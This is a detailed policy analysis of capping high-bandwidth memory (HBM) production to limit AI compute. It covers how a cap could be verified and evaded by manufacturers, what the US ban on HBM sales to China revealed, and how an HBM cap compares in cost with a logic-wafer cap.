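Most of the details on South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Idaho come from Kwon (2026), *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수*. Micron moved the first machine into its $7 billion Singapore plant on 19 November 2026, but a labour dispute has effectively stopped work on its new factory in Taoyuan, Taiwan. Its Japanese expansion is part of an investment of about $9.3 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production*). Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) gives the dates for Samsung's packaging plant and SK Hynix's Indiana plant, and reports that the Indiana plant is a year behind its original schedule.

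SK Hynix's Indiana plant will package HBM but will not make DRAM (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix breaks ground on US$4 billion Indiana plant*). SK Hynix will ship finished DRAM wafers there from South Korea. Inspectors could check these shipments by comparing Korean export records with American import records and the plant's own wafer count.

### Converting ordinary DRAM lines

HBM begins on the same lines as ordinary DRAM, so a maker could exceed its quota without a new factory. It would need only more tools for TSVs, solder bumps and stacking. Patel and colleagues call the TSV tools the main bottleneck.

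Memory makers already move DRAM capacity between products. Micron told investors in 2025 that as more of its products switched to its newest DRAM process, capacity on the previous process would support growth in HBM. Inspectors who saw only the wafer line could not tell a shift to HBM from normal business.

A maker could break out of an agreement more quickly under a lower cap. Under a cap at present output, it would have to buy more TSV and bonding tools to exceed the limit, and inspectors could watch for the orders. A cap at 40% of present output would leave the makers with enough tools to make 2.5 times the permitted amount. They could restart the idle tools at once, although the first extra stacks would take months to finish. Governments could lengthen the delay by moving the idle tools to guarded storage or dismantling them.

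A secret stacking plant is also possible and could be much smaller than a memory factory. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will cost more than $4 billion, employ about 1,000 people and process several hundred thousand DRAM wafers a year, according to *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동* (Kwon, 2026). If cost rises in proportion to size, a plant a tenth as large would cost about $400 million.

Suppose the smaller plant processed 30,000 wafers a year, with 300 working dies per wafer, and 90% of its 12-layer stacks worked. It would make 675,000 stacks a year, enough for about 84,000 Rubins. That is roughly a tenth of what Nvidia would ship in a year at its December 2026 rate. But the plant would need only 2,500 wafers a month, or 1% of the HBM capacity Samsung planned for the end of 2026. Inspectors could easily miss a loss that small if they relied on wafer counts alone. They would also have to watch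 ordinary DRAM lines as well as HBM lines.

HBM is easier to police than AI logic chips because its TSVs are visible on the wafer and require extra equipment. AI logic dies and phone processors can be made on the same machines and differ only in their design. To enforce a logic cap that covered only AI wafers, inspectors would have to examine designs that companies guard closely, and a manufacturer could switch from phones to AI without adding any tools.

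A cap on all leading-edge logic wafers would be even simpler to check. Inspectors could count every wafer without asking what it was for, and a manufacturer already at full capacity would need new production lines to exceed the limit.

### The dependence on a few toolmakers

Stacking depends on specialised machines from very few suppliers. According to Patel and colleagues, the South Korean company Hanmi built a near monopoly in bonding machines for HBM after the market leaders, Besi and ASMPT, had ignored that market. SK Hynix bought all its bonding machines for HBM from Hanmi until autumn 2024, when it placed a large order with a competitor, Hanwha, allegedly at a higher price.

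In early April 2025, Hanmi withdrew its service staff from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues estimated that without the staff, SK Hynix would have to stop shipping its main HBM products within months, or perhaps weeks. Hanwha had not yet delivered its machines, and a batch of machines from ASMPT did not work for 12-layer HBM3E. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, which then sent its staff back.

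The episode suggests that toolmakers could help enforce an agreement. Inspectors could use toolmakers' sales and service records to find the bonding machines, including any in undeclared plants. Governments could also order toolmakers to stop servicing a company's machines if it broke the cap, which might cut its output before it built up a large supply.

The threat would be weaker against a memory maker that had prepared by training its own technicians and storing spare parts. The estimate of weeks or months is also untested, because SK Hynix did not run out of HBM. Hanmi's rivals are improving their machines too. And if South Korea itself left the agreement, it could order Hanmi to keep working.

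### What research on verification has found

Researchers who study how to enforce AI agreements generally favour monitoring the supply chain. In their broad survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. They point out that few companies make the chips, whereas developers could spread a training run over many data centres. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work well, including for checking claims about chip production. These methods seem particularly useful for HBM, because engineers at a stacking plant would know if stacks were missing.

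*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its highest readiness rating to spotting new chip factories and to confirming that a factory has shut down, for example through satellite images and electricity use. Inspections to check that a factory stays within an output limit or makes only approved designs get a medium rating, meaning they still need significant work. A memory cap would depend mostly on inspections of this kind, since shutting a DRAM factory would also cut off memory for phones and PCs.

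*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how well production controls and searches for hidden chips would work if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, so that smaller data centres mattered. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. But 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Production controls would remain more effective because inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory, whatever the size of the data centre it goes to.

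Koopmanschap and Barten think production controls are technically sufficient today, partly because only three companies make HBM. They argue that, in the worst case, governments could stop production altogether. They also think nobody could secretly build a factory that makes leading AI chips.

That last argument is weaker for memory, because a cheater could divert wafers from a declared factory and would have to hide only the stacking. Still, hidden stacks are of little use until they are packaged with logic dies, so monitoring advanced packaging would provide a second chance to detect the stacks.

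None of these three works tests a cap on memory. Scher and Thiergart examine the location of chips, the size of training runs and the evaluation of models, but not production limits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles such as a company's refusal to show inspectors its yields. They also do not work out how the United States and China would check each other. Of the eight proposals they compare, two include production caps and three include factory inspections, but none includes both. Both proposals with caps include production tracking, and one of them is the draft treaty whose Article VI covers HBM factories.

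### Auditing stocks at the start

To interpret later counts, inspectors would need to know how many stacks existed when the cap began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing AI chips when an agreement starts, with searches for the rest. If controls on new production worked, no more searches would be needed. The same approach could apply to HBM.

The audit would have to cover finished stacks at memory makers, chip designers and packaging plants. It would also have to cover base dies and DRAM wafers with TSVs, because a maker could otherwise declare few stacks and assemble thousands more the next week. A finished stack is less than a millimetre thick, so inspectors would probably learn more from sales records than from searching warehouses.

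Memory makers can hold large stocks. In September 2025, Micron had 124 days of inventory across the whole company, including ordinary DRAM and flash. HBM stocks are probably smaller, since buyers want all the HBM they can get. But if a maker held 124 days of HBM, and governments then capped production at 40% of its former level, the stock would equal about 85% of a year's quota.

Exempting these stocks would reward makers for building them up before the cap. It would be better to seal declared stacks in monitored storage and deduct them from the owner's quota as they leave. Chip designers have no production quota, so governments would have to deduct their stacks from the manufacturer's quota or the overall cap. The treaty could also require each new base die to carry a registered serial number. Any later stack without one would be evidence of hidden production or an undeclared stock.

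A freeze on new memory generations would make hoarding more attractive. Normally, stored stacks lose value when new accelerators need a newer kind of memory. Under a freeze, stacks of the permitted generation would stay useful for years, and inspectors would have to track them for as long as the freeze lasted.

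## What the ban on HBM sales to China shows

The US ban on selling HBM to China is the closest thing to a real test of limiting memory. Chinese companies hoarded HBM on a large scale in 2024, while the United States was preparing the ban. The ban cut off one country's buyers but let the makers produce as much as they liked, so it is better evidence of how chip designers cope with a shortage of HBM than of what would happen if world production fell.

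### What the rule banned

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its December 2024 rule that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM stacks. Since 31 December 2024, companies have needed a licence to send separate stacks to China. The rule also covers stacks made in South Korea, because the United States claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology. BIS normally refuses licences for sales to Chinese companies and grants them for sales to foreign companies working in China. It also issued a temporary licence, valid until 31 December 2026, that lets companies build HBM into less sensitive goods such as consumer electronics.

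Chinese companies could still buy HBM mounted on permitted processors, such as Nvidia's H20, which has more memory than the H100 but is far slower at arithmetic. The United States banned the H20 for a time and then agreed to license it, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

The H200 licences described earlier, which began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), opened a larger route for HBM into China. If Nvidia sold the full quota that IFP estimated, its H200s would carry 4.7 million stacks of HBM3E to China, with a total bandwidth of about 3.8 million terabytes per second. These figures are upper limits, and actual sales could be lower.

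Chinese companies could also rent accelerators abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models on an American company's cloud in the United States, according to Patel and colleagues. BIS restricted this kind of access on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more processing power than the equivalent of about 760 H200s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new control does not apply to separate HBM stacks, which the 2024 rule already covers.

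### The stockpile

American officials had signalled for nine months that a ban was coming, according to AI Frontiers, and companies then had four more weeks to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, including 7 million in those four weeks. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western accelerator designers, so it had memory to spare. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. AI Frontiers gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung.

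Epoch AI values the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. Most were an old type, HBM2E, with 16 gigabytes per stack, so the price is $12.50 per gigabyte. This is close to the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM.

The $1.4 billion value also fits the size of the market. World HBM sales averaged $4.5 billion per quarter in 2024. At that rate, the 38% that went to buyers other than the four big American designers in the last quarter would be worth about $1.7 billion. The stack count and dollar value are therefore consistent. But $1.4 billion is nearly as much as all makers sold in an average month of 2024, so Samsung probably shipped much of this memory from stock.

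Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later calculated that some was left:

- Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 Ascend 910B accelerators with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 of the newer 910C with 128 gigabytes. Allowing for a packaging yield of 80%, these used about 122 million gigabytes.
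- The remaining 45 million gigabytes were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Smuggled memory made the stockpile last longer, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. The stockpile has thus reduced the ban's effect for well over a year. On the same assumptions, Huawei's share of the 7 million stacks bought in the last four weeks was enough for about 560,000 910Cs, or eight months of its total output at the 2025 rate.

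### What limited Huawei in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that memory, not logic, would limit Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, would have capacity for about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 of them.

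They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million would be enough for 250,000 only if none were lost in packaging, and 300,000 would require 2.4 million. They thought Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends of all kinds unless it got more foreign HBM. Huawei's own plans were more ambitious, with a target of about 600,000 910Cs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

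China's requests in trade talks supported the view that memory was the scarcer part. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to machines for printing logic chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches the number the company expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory came from. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the bandwidth of each.

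| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Bandwidth of each | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 1.2 million TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 3.2 TB/s | 1.4 million TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 4 TB/s | 1.0 million TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 4 TB/s | 0.3 million TB/s |

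The forecast of a total below one million was too low, mainly because half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which don't use HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, and it probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, which Patel and colleagues had mentioned but dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR makes up only 31% of Huawei's output by bandwidth.

The forecast about HBM itself was much more accurate. Huawei's output of chips with HBM is 750,000, slightly less than the 800,000 it made in 2025, even though SMIC had more capacity. Foreign HBM still provides about 44% of the bandwidth of the chips made in 2026.

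The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is just below the predicted range, but this is only weak confirmation of the prediction. Epoch AI based the estimate partly on SemiAnalysis's own figures for CXMT's wafers. The 950DT also holds less memory than the 910C, 96 gigabytes in the version Epoch AI assumes. Finally, Epoch AI treats each year's wafer figure as a rate that CXMT reaches only in December, and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator. Together these timing assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

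Even 240,000 may be too high. The 950DT needs memory at least as good as HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT was up to two months away from limited production of HBM3E. To supply that many chips, CXMT would need to have made a lot of HBM3 earlier in the year.

### Leaks

Foreign HBM kept reaching China after the ban. The best-documented route was the trade in removable Samsung stacks described earlier. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday were suppliers, and Epoch AI repeats the allegation. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed the trade had stopped after they exposed it, because the two companies' revenue had returned to normal.

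Epoch AI used the same revenue to estimate how much HBM leaked. It treated all revenue above each company's usual monthly level as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. It concluded that Huawei received enough HBM for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. Revenue can rise for reasons other than smuggling, and the method misses any smuggler that does not publish its sales.

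Smuggling seems to have continued by other routes. According to Reuters, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. Buyers would not pay that much if smuggling had come close to ending the shortage. AI Frontiers argues that BIS has too few resources to stop the trade and supports a 60% increase in the agency's budget.

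### China's own memory

In February 2026, AI Frontiers reported that CXMT was still making second-generation HBM, comparable to South Korean products from 2016. By the end of August, CXMT had begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. The company has since sent samples to several Chinese chip designers.

CXMT's new HBM3E is well behind its foreign equivalents. Reuters reports that only 20–30% of it is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT is going ahead because its customers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% as memory has become more expensive. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it could make about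 two to three and a half times as much usable HBM from the same wafers.

Huawei announced its own brand of HBM in September 2025, but this supply may not be separate from what other Chinese companies make. AI Frontiers said CXMT might make most of it, and Epoch AI assumes that the Chinese HBM in the 950DT comes from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC.

Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking tools as well as memory. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, which would have barred American companies from selling to it without a licence. The United States left CXMT off the list after what AI Frontiers describes as extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that earned 45% of its revenue in China. An analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT probably had enough tools to produce HBM through 2026 or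 2027.

CXMT can also still buy some of the tools it needs. American rules exempt Japanese and Dutch companies from many equipment controls, and Patel and colleagues report that Japanese suppliers can sell CXMT leading machines for forming TSVs. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET are building their own capacity to form TSVs and stack chips, so controls on CXMT alone would miss part of the industry.

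SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Samsung planned to have capacity for about 250,000 a month by the end of 2026.

### Did the ban work?

Patel and colleagues argue that the ban worked. They estimate that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for every logic die that China's advanced factories could produce. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that SMIC would make nothing else on its advanced lines. Huawei would also have needed more than 40 million HBM stacks, three times the entire stockpile, and would have had to outbid American companies for them during a shortage.

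Epoch AI similarly says that American export controls as a whole have made Huawei's progress slower and more expensive. It estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Memory accounts for only part of this gap. Other controls keep Huawei from the most advanced logic processes, and its software is less mature than Nvidia's. BIS also introduced the HBM ban alongside new controls on chipmaking tools, so the ban's effect is hard to isolate.

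The opposing argument is that bans give China more reason to build its own industry. A version of this argument lies behind the American decision to allow H200 sales. AI Frontiers explains that supporters of the sales think Chinese companies with access to American chips will not want Huawei's. Epoch AI partly agrees, saying that export controls push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips and that their feedback helps Huawei improve its software. CXMT's decision to sell HBM at such low yields is more direct evidence, because it would have found few buyers if cheap Samsung stacks had been available.

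Patel and colleagues reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls and would continue without them. In their view, American sales only meet China's needs until its own production grows. The timing of CXMT's programme does not show whether the controls prompted it. Reuters reports that the company began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, when the United States was signalling the ban.

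Both sides are probably partly right. The ban seems to have brought forward CXMT's first sales of advanced HBM, but it also cut off far more foreign memory than CXMT can yet replace. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM, it will produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia even in 2028. The memory shortfall will shrink as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028.

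### How far the lesson carries to a global cap

The ban shifted HBM to American chip designers without reducing the world's supply. It may have slightly increased the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's 2026 chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's and have almost the same bandwidth per gigabyte. Making memory for Nvidia instead of Huawei therefore raises the world's pretraining capacity and hardly changes its decode capacity. A global cap would reduce the total supply of HBM, so the American buyers who gained from the ban would lose too.

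Smuggling would also work differently under a global cap. Under the ban, Chinese buyers can draw on a large foreign supply, and every stack they obtain adds to what China has. Under a cap, diverting a stack that inspectors had already counted would just move computing power between users, and only undeclared production would add to the total. However, memory would be scarce everywhere, so far more buyers would have a reason to pay for undeclared stacks.

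China's response to the ban is most relevant to a cap that some countries refused to join. If China stayed out, CXMT could expand while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron cut back, and it could sell to foreign customers who currently have better suppliers. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that Chinese makers produce about 1% of the world's usable HBM in 2026 and will produce about 6% in 2028. If a cap halved everyone else's output in 2028, the Chinese share would rise to about 11%. To replace all the lost memory, Chinese makers would have to produce nine times their forecast output for that year.

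They could not do that quickly. Epoch AI thinks CXMT's HBM wafer capacity could grow tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030, to about three times the level forecast for 2028. A cap that excluded China could therefore restrict world supply for several years, though high prices and government money might speed up CXMT's expansion. The United States and South Korea would have to accept that China was catching up during that time.

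How long such a cap lasted would depend largely on control over chipmaking tools. In 2024 the United States did not persuade Japan to give up Tokyo Electron's sales to CXMT. A cap would make persuading Japan harder, because toolmakers would also lose orders from the three big memory makers and depend more on customers outside the agreement.

Huawei's 950PR shows how a large chip designer responds when it cannot get enough HBM, which is useful evidence whether or not China joined in limiting it. Huawei had the chip in mass production by early 2026, little more than a year after the ban took effect. But it used the substitute memory only for prefill and kept its scarce HBM for decode, and Epoch AI finds no other chip without HBM in Huawei's roadmap through 2029.

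## Comparing the cost with a limit on logic wafers

A government that could enforce a cap on HBM could probably cap logic wafers instead. The loss of AI work is about the same whichever part is capped, even though AI companies spend far more on memory than on logic.

### The loss that every cap has in common

A government could prevent the production of 36,000 Rubin GPUs a month by blocking either the 72,000 logic dies or the 288,000 stacks of HBM that they need. Either way, the world loses the same GPUs and the work they would have done.

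Suppose that a GPU would do work worth $100,000 over its life, and that building, housing and powering it would use $40,000 of labour, materials and equipment. Preventing that GPU from being made costs society $60,000, before counting any benefit from slower AI. The loss is the same whether the missing part is memory or logic, because either way the buyer loses the whole GPU and the other parts are freed for other uses.

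The costs of two caps that prevent the same number of chips can therefore differ in only five ways:

- **Harm to other users.** A cap may also take supplies from people who are not building AI.
- **Use of the freed capacity.** Factories that stop making AI parts may be able to make something valuable instead.
- **Substitution.** Companies may redesign their products to need less of the capped part, which costs money and weakens the cap.
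- **Monitoring.** Some limits need more inspectors and more access to company secrets.
- **The scarcity price.** A cap raises the price of what it limits, and somebody collects the difference.

The argument assumes that every chip needs fixed amounts of logic and memory. Designers can change those amounts, so the two caps affect different kinds of AI work.

### A cap on all leading-edge wafers

The four largest American AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that manufacturers make 100 wafers, that AI uses 12 of them, and that AI companies outbid everyone else. A cap of 50 wafers would take 50 of the 88 that go into phones, PCs and other products, and none from AI. A cap of 12 would leave other users with no wafers and still not reduce the number of AI accelerators. To halve AI's supply, governments would have to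 stop 94% of production.

AI companies could afford to bid this way because logic is a small part of their costs. If the price of every logic wafer had doubled in 2025, the four designers would have paid about 13% more for their components, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

However, CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, even if they pay less. If a cap had cut every customer's supply by the same percentage in 2025, other users would have lost about seven wafers for each one AI lost. The real result would probably lie between this case and one in which TSMC sells to the highest bidder. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) found that AI customers were getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026.

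The harm to other users is shrinking as AI takes a larger share of the wafers. The table shows how the effects of a cap would vary with AI's share. Its 3-nanometre shares are the SemiAnalysis estimates given earlier, which come from Chiam and colleagues.

| Wafers under the cap | AI's share | Cut before AI loses any, if it outbids everyone | Cut needed to halve AI's supply, if it outbids everyone | Other wafers lost per AI wafer, if all buyers lose equally |
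|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm, 2025 | 12% | 88% | 94% | 7.3 |
| 3–5 nm, 2026 | At least 27% | Up to 73% | Up to 87% | Up to 2.7 |
| 3 nm only, 2026 | 60% | 40% | 70% | 0.7 |
| 3 nm only, 2027 | 86% | 14% | 57% | 0.2 |

The second row is a rough calculation. TechNode (2026) reported that TSMC could process 160,000–175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. If AI took 60% of them, it would use at least 1.15 million a year. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 suggest that TSMC also makes 2.3 million 5-nanometre wafers a year. AI's share of the combined total would then be at least 27%, even if it used none of the 5-nanometre wafers, and TSMC still makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips on those lines. The 2026 and 2027 shares also include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI systems, but the 2025 share does not.

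The 2026 loss would still be large for phone buyers. A wafer yields at most about 32 pairs of dies for Rubin, or roughly 600 phone processors if each measures 100 square millimetres. If 2.7 other wafers are lost for every AI wafer prevented, preventing one Rubin would mean about 50 fewer phone processors.

By 2027, governments could avoid most of this harm by capping only 3-nanometre wafers. But the 86% share is high partly because phone makers plan to move to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and AI chip designers could follow them. AMD already plans to use that process for some dies in its MI400 accelerator.

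Later processes will also vary in who uses them. SemiAnalysis expects phone makers to skip TSMC's A16 process, which suits data-centre chips, so a cap on A16 would hardly affect phones. It expects Apple to take 67% of the capacity of the next process, A14, so a cap on that process would fall mainly on Apple's customers.

### A cap on AI wafers only

A fairer comparison is with a logic cap that covers only wafers for AI accelerators. Phone and PC makers would keep their wafers and could buy the ones no longer used for AI. If AI's 60% share of 3-nanometre output fell by half in 2026, the share available to everyone else would rise from 40% to 70%.

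A cap on logic wafers would free memory capacity too. Each Rubin that Nvidia could not build for lack of logic dies would leave eight stacks of HBM without a buyer, and memory makers could convert the production lines for those stacks to ordinary DRAM. An HBM cap would likewise free logic wafers. Two caps that kept the same accelerators from being built would therefore free the same logic, memory and packaging capacity, if the accelerators' design did not change.

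Most of the HBM cap's cost advantage disappears when it is compared with a logic cap. Under a logic cap, designers would put more memory beside each die, leaving less DRAM for phones and PCs, while under an HBM cap they would use more logic for each gigabyte of memory, leaving fewer logic wafers for other users. The HBM cap would still have a small advantage because memory is currently worth more to those users. Phone sales are falling for lack of affordable memory, not for lack of processors.

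The same redesigns determine what kind of AI work each cap would slow. Suppose a logic cap cut Rubin production from 72,000 a month to 36,000, and Nvidia could fit 16 stacks on each GPU instead of eight. In the earlier Llama 3 70B example, each GPU would produce about 12,600 tokens per second. All 36,000 would produce about 450 million, compared with about 390 million from the original 72,000. A logic cap could therefore halve pretraining capacity without reducing decode capacity.

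That is an extreme case, because designers do not have room for eight stacks around each of today's full-size dies, though they could move partway toward that number. A government that wanted to restrict very large pretraining runs should therefore prefer a logic cap, and one that wanted to restrict reinforcement learning or the use of finished models should prefer a memory cap.

A logic cap would also cover chips that hold their models in SRAM, which an HBM cap would miss. The main weakness of a logic cap is that officials would have to decide which wafers were for AI. Nvidia's Vera processor and networking chips use the same 3-nanometre process as Rubin and work in the same racks, but they are not accelerators. If the cap did not count chips like these, designers would have an incentive to move arithmetic onto them. An HBM cap would require fewer decisions about which products were for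 AI, and inspectors could check compliance more easily.

### What an HBM cap would free for other users

Each gigabyte of HBM that manufacturers do not produce frees enough wafer capacity for three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory, because of the difference in wafer use described earlier. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) also reports this difference. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with HBM4E.

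Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much memory a cap would free. They calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits, or about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand. This implies that total HBM demand is about 4.3 billion gigabytes, or 9% of all DRAM demand. The table shows the effect of halving HBM demand.

| | If HBM takes 3 times the wafers | If HBM takes 4 times the wafers |
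|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary DRAM that makers could produce instead | 6.5 billion GB | 8.7 billion GB |
| Increase in the supply of ordinary DRAM | 14% | 19% |
| Compared with all memory in new consumer devices | 47% | 62% |

Making fewer accelerators would also reduce demand for the ordinary memory used with them. Each Vera processor serves two Rubins. Nvidia planned to give it 1,536 gigabytes of LPDDR but has since decided to halve that. Each Rubin therefore accounts for about 384 gigabytes of LPDDR, in addition to its 288 gigabytes of HBM. Making one fewer Rubin would free enough capacity for 1,250–1,540 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for about 160–190 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

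This memory would be valuable because the shortage has become severe:

- **Phones.** World shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC, a market research firm, expects them to fall to 953 million in 2027, the lowest number since 2012, while the average price rises by 16.5% to $682, as reported by Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.
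- **Cheap phones.** IDC expects shipments to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).
- **PCs.** IDC expects shipments to fall by another 11.2% in 2027, as reported by Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*.
- **Servers and other equipment.** Meta plans to keep some older data centres running longer because it cannot get enough new servers, according to CNAS. CSIS reports higher costs for Ericsson's mobile base stations. It adds that carmakers cannot easily change memory suppliers because they take a long time to approve new parts.

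IDC forecasts about 314 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025. At 8 gigabytes each, those phones would need 2.5 billion gigabytes of memory. Makers could produce that much by cutting HBM output by about a fifth and converting the capacity to phone memory. This only compares quantities, since some people would still not buy phones, but it shows that even a moderate cap on HBM could matter to other memory users.

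However, other users would not get all of the freed memory. 凤凰网 reports that multiyear agreements and locked-in AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity. Cloud companies also need ordinary DRAM for the servers that run AI agents, and they could outbid phone makers for it.

The benefit would also take time. Hunt reports that IDC expects no relief until late 2028, and that its analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools. This makes it less likely that an HBM cap would quickly make laptops cheap again. Chiam and colleagues find that HBM now absorbs most of the growth in DRAM capacity. A cap at current output would free no DRAM capacity at first, but it would direct future growth to ordinary memory.

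### Why memory's large cost share matters little

HBM is the most expensive component of an AI accelerator. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components, in billions of dollars. "Other" includes circuit boards and parts that deliver power.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 60% |
| Advanced packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 16% |
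| Logic | 3.1 | 7.0 | 13% |
| Other | 2.8 | 5.3 | 10% |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | |

Memory's share reached 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI gives a range of 54–73%, which allows for errors in its component estimates all shifting the share in the same direction. The totals exclude the cost of data centres and networking equipment.

These shares show how buyers divide their spending, not how much society loses when a part is missing. In 2021, for example, carmakers left unfinished cars worth tens of thousands of dollars each on factory lots because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that this shortage cost the industry $210 billion. The loss depended on the value of the cars, and it would have been the same if the missing part had cost $1,000.

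An AI chip's work is also worth far more than its components. Epoch AI estimates that an H200's components cost $3,480. At the typical rental price of about $4.00 an hour at the end of 2025, a customer would pay that much in 36 days. The rent also covers electricity, buildings and the rest of the server, but the chip can work for years.

Cost shares affect prices. In 2025, a 22% rise in HBM prices would have added as much to the four designers' costs as a doubling of logic prices. Cost shares also indicate which companies have the most sales at stake, and therefore which governments would object most.

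### Who would collect the scarcity price

Companies in a cartel agree to produce less so that they can charge more. A government quota would force memory makers to produce less too, which would raise prices. If the makers received their quotas for free, they could keep the extra profit from the higher prices.

Buyers could probably afford a large increase in the price of HBM. Bernstein forecasts a price of $53 per gigabyte, or about $15,300 for the HBM in a Rubin. It also expects a rack of 72 Rubins to cost $9.1 million, or about $126,000 per GPU. Doubling the price of HBM would raise the cost of a rack by only about 12%, and memory makers would earn the same revenue from half the volume. Since customers already ask SK Hynix for more than twice the HBM it can supply, the price might more than double.

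Scarcity is already raising the prices that memory makers charge. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ganglani, a margin of 80%. This profit came from ordinary memory as well as HBM. In January 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reported forecasts that the three makers' ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 54–116% that year and their HBM prices by only 1–22%, but still described HBM as more profitable. By March, Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM had neared or passed those on HBM.

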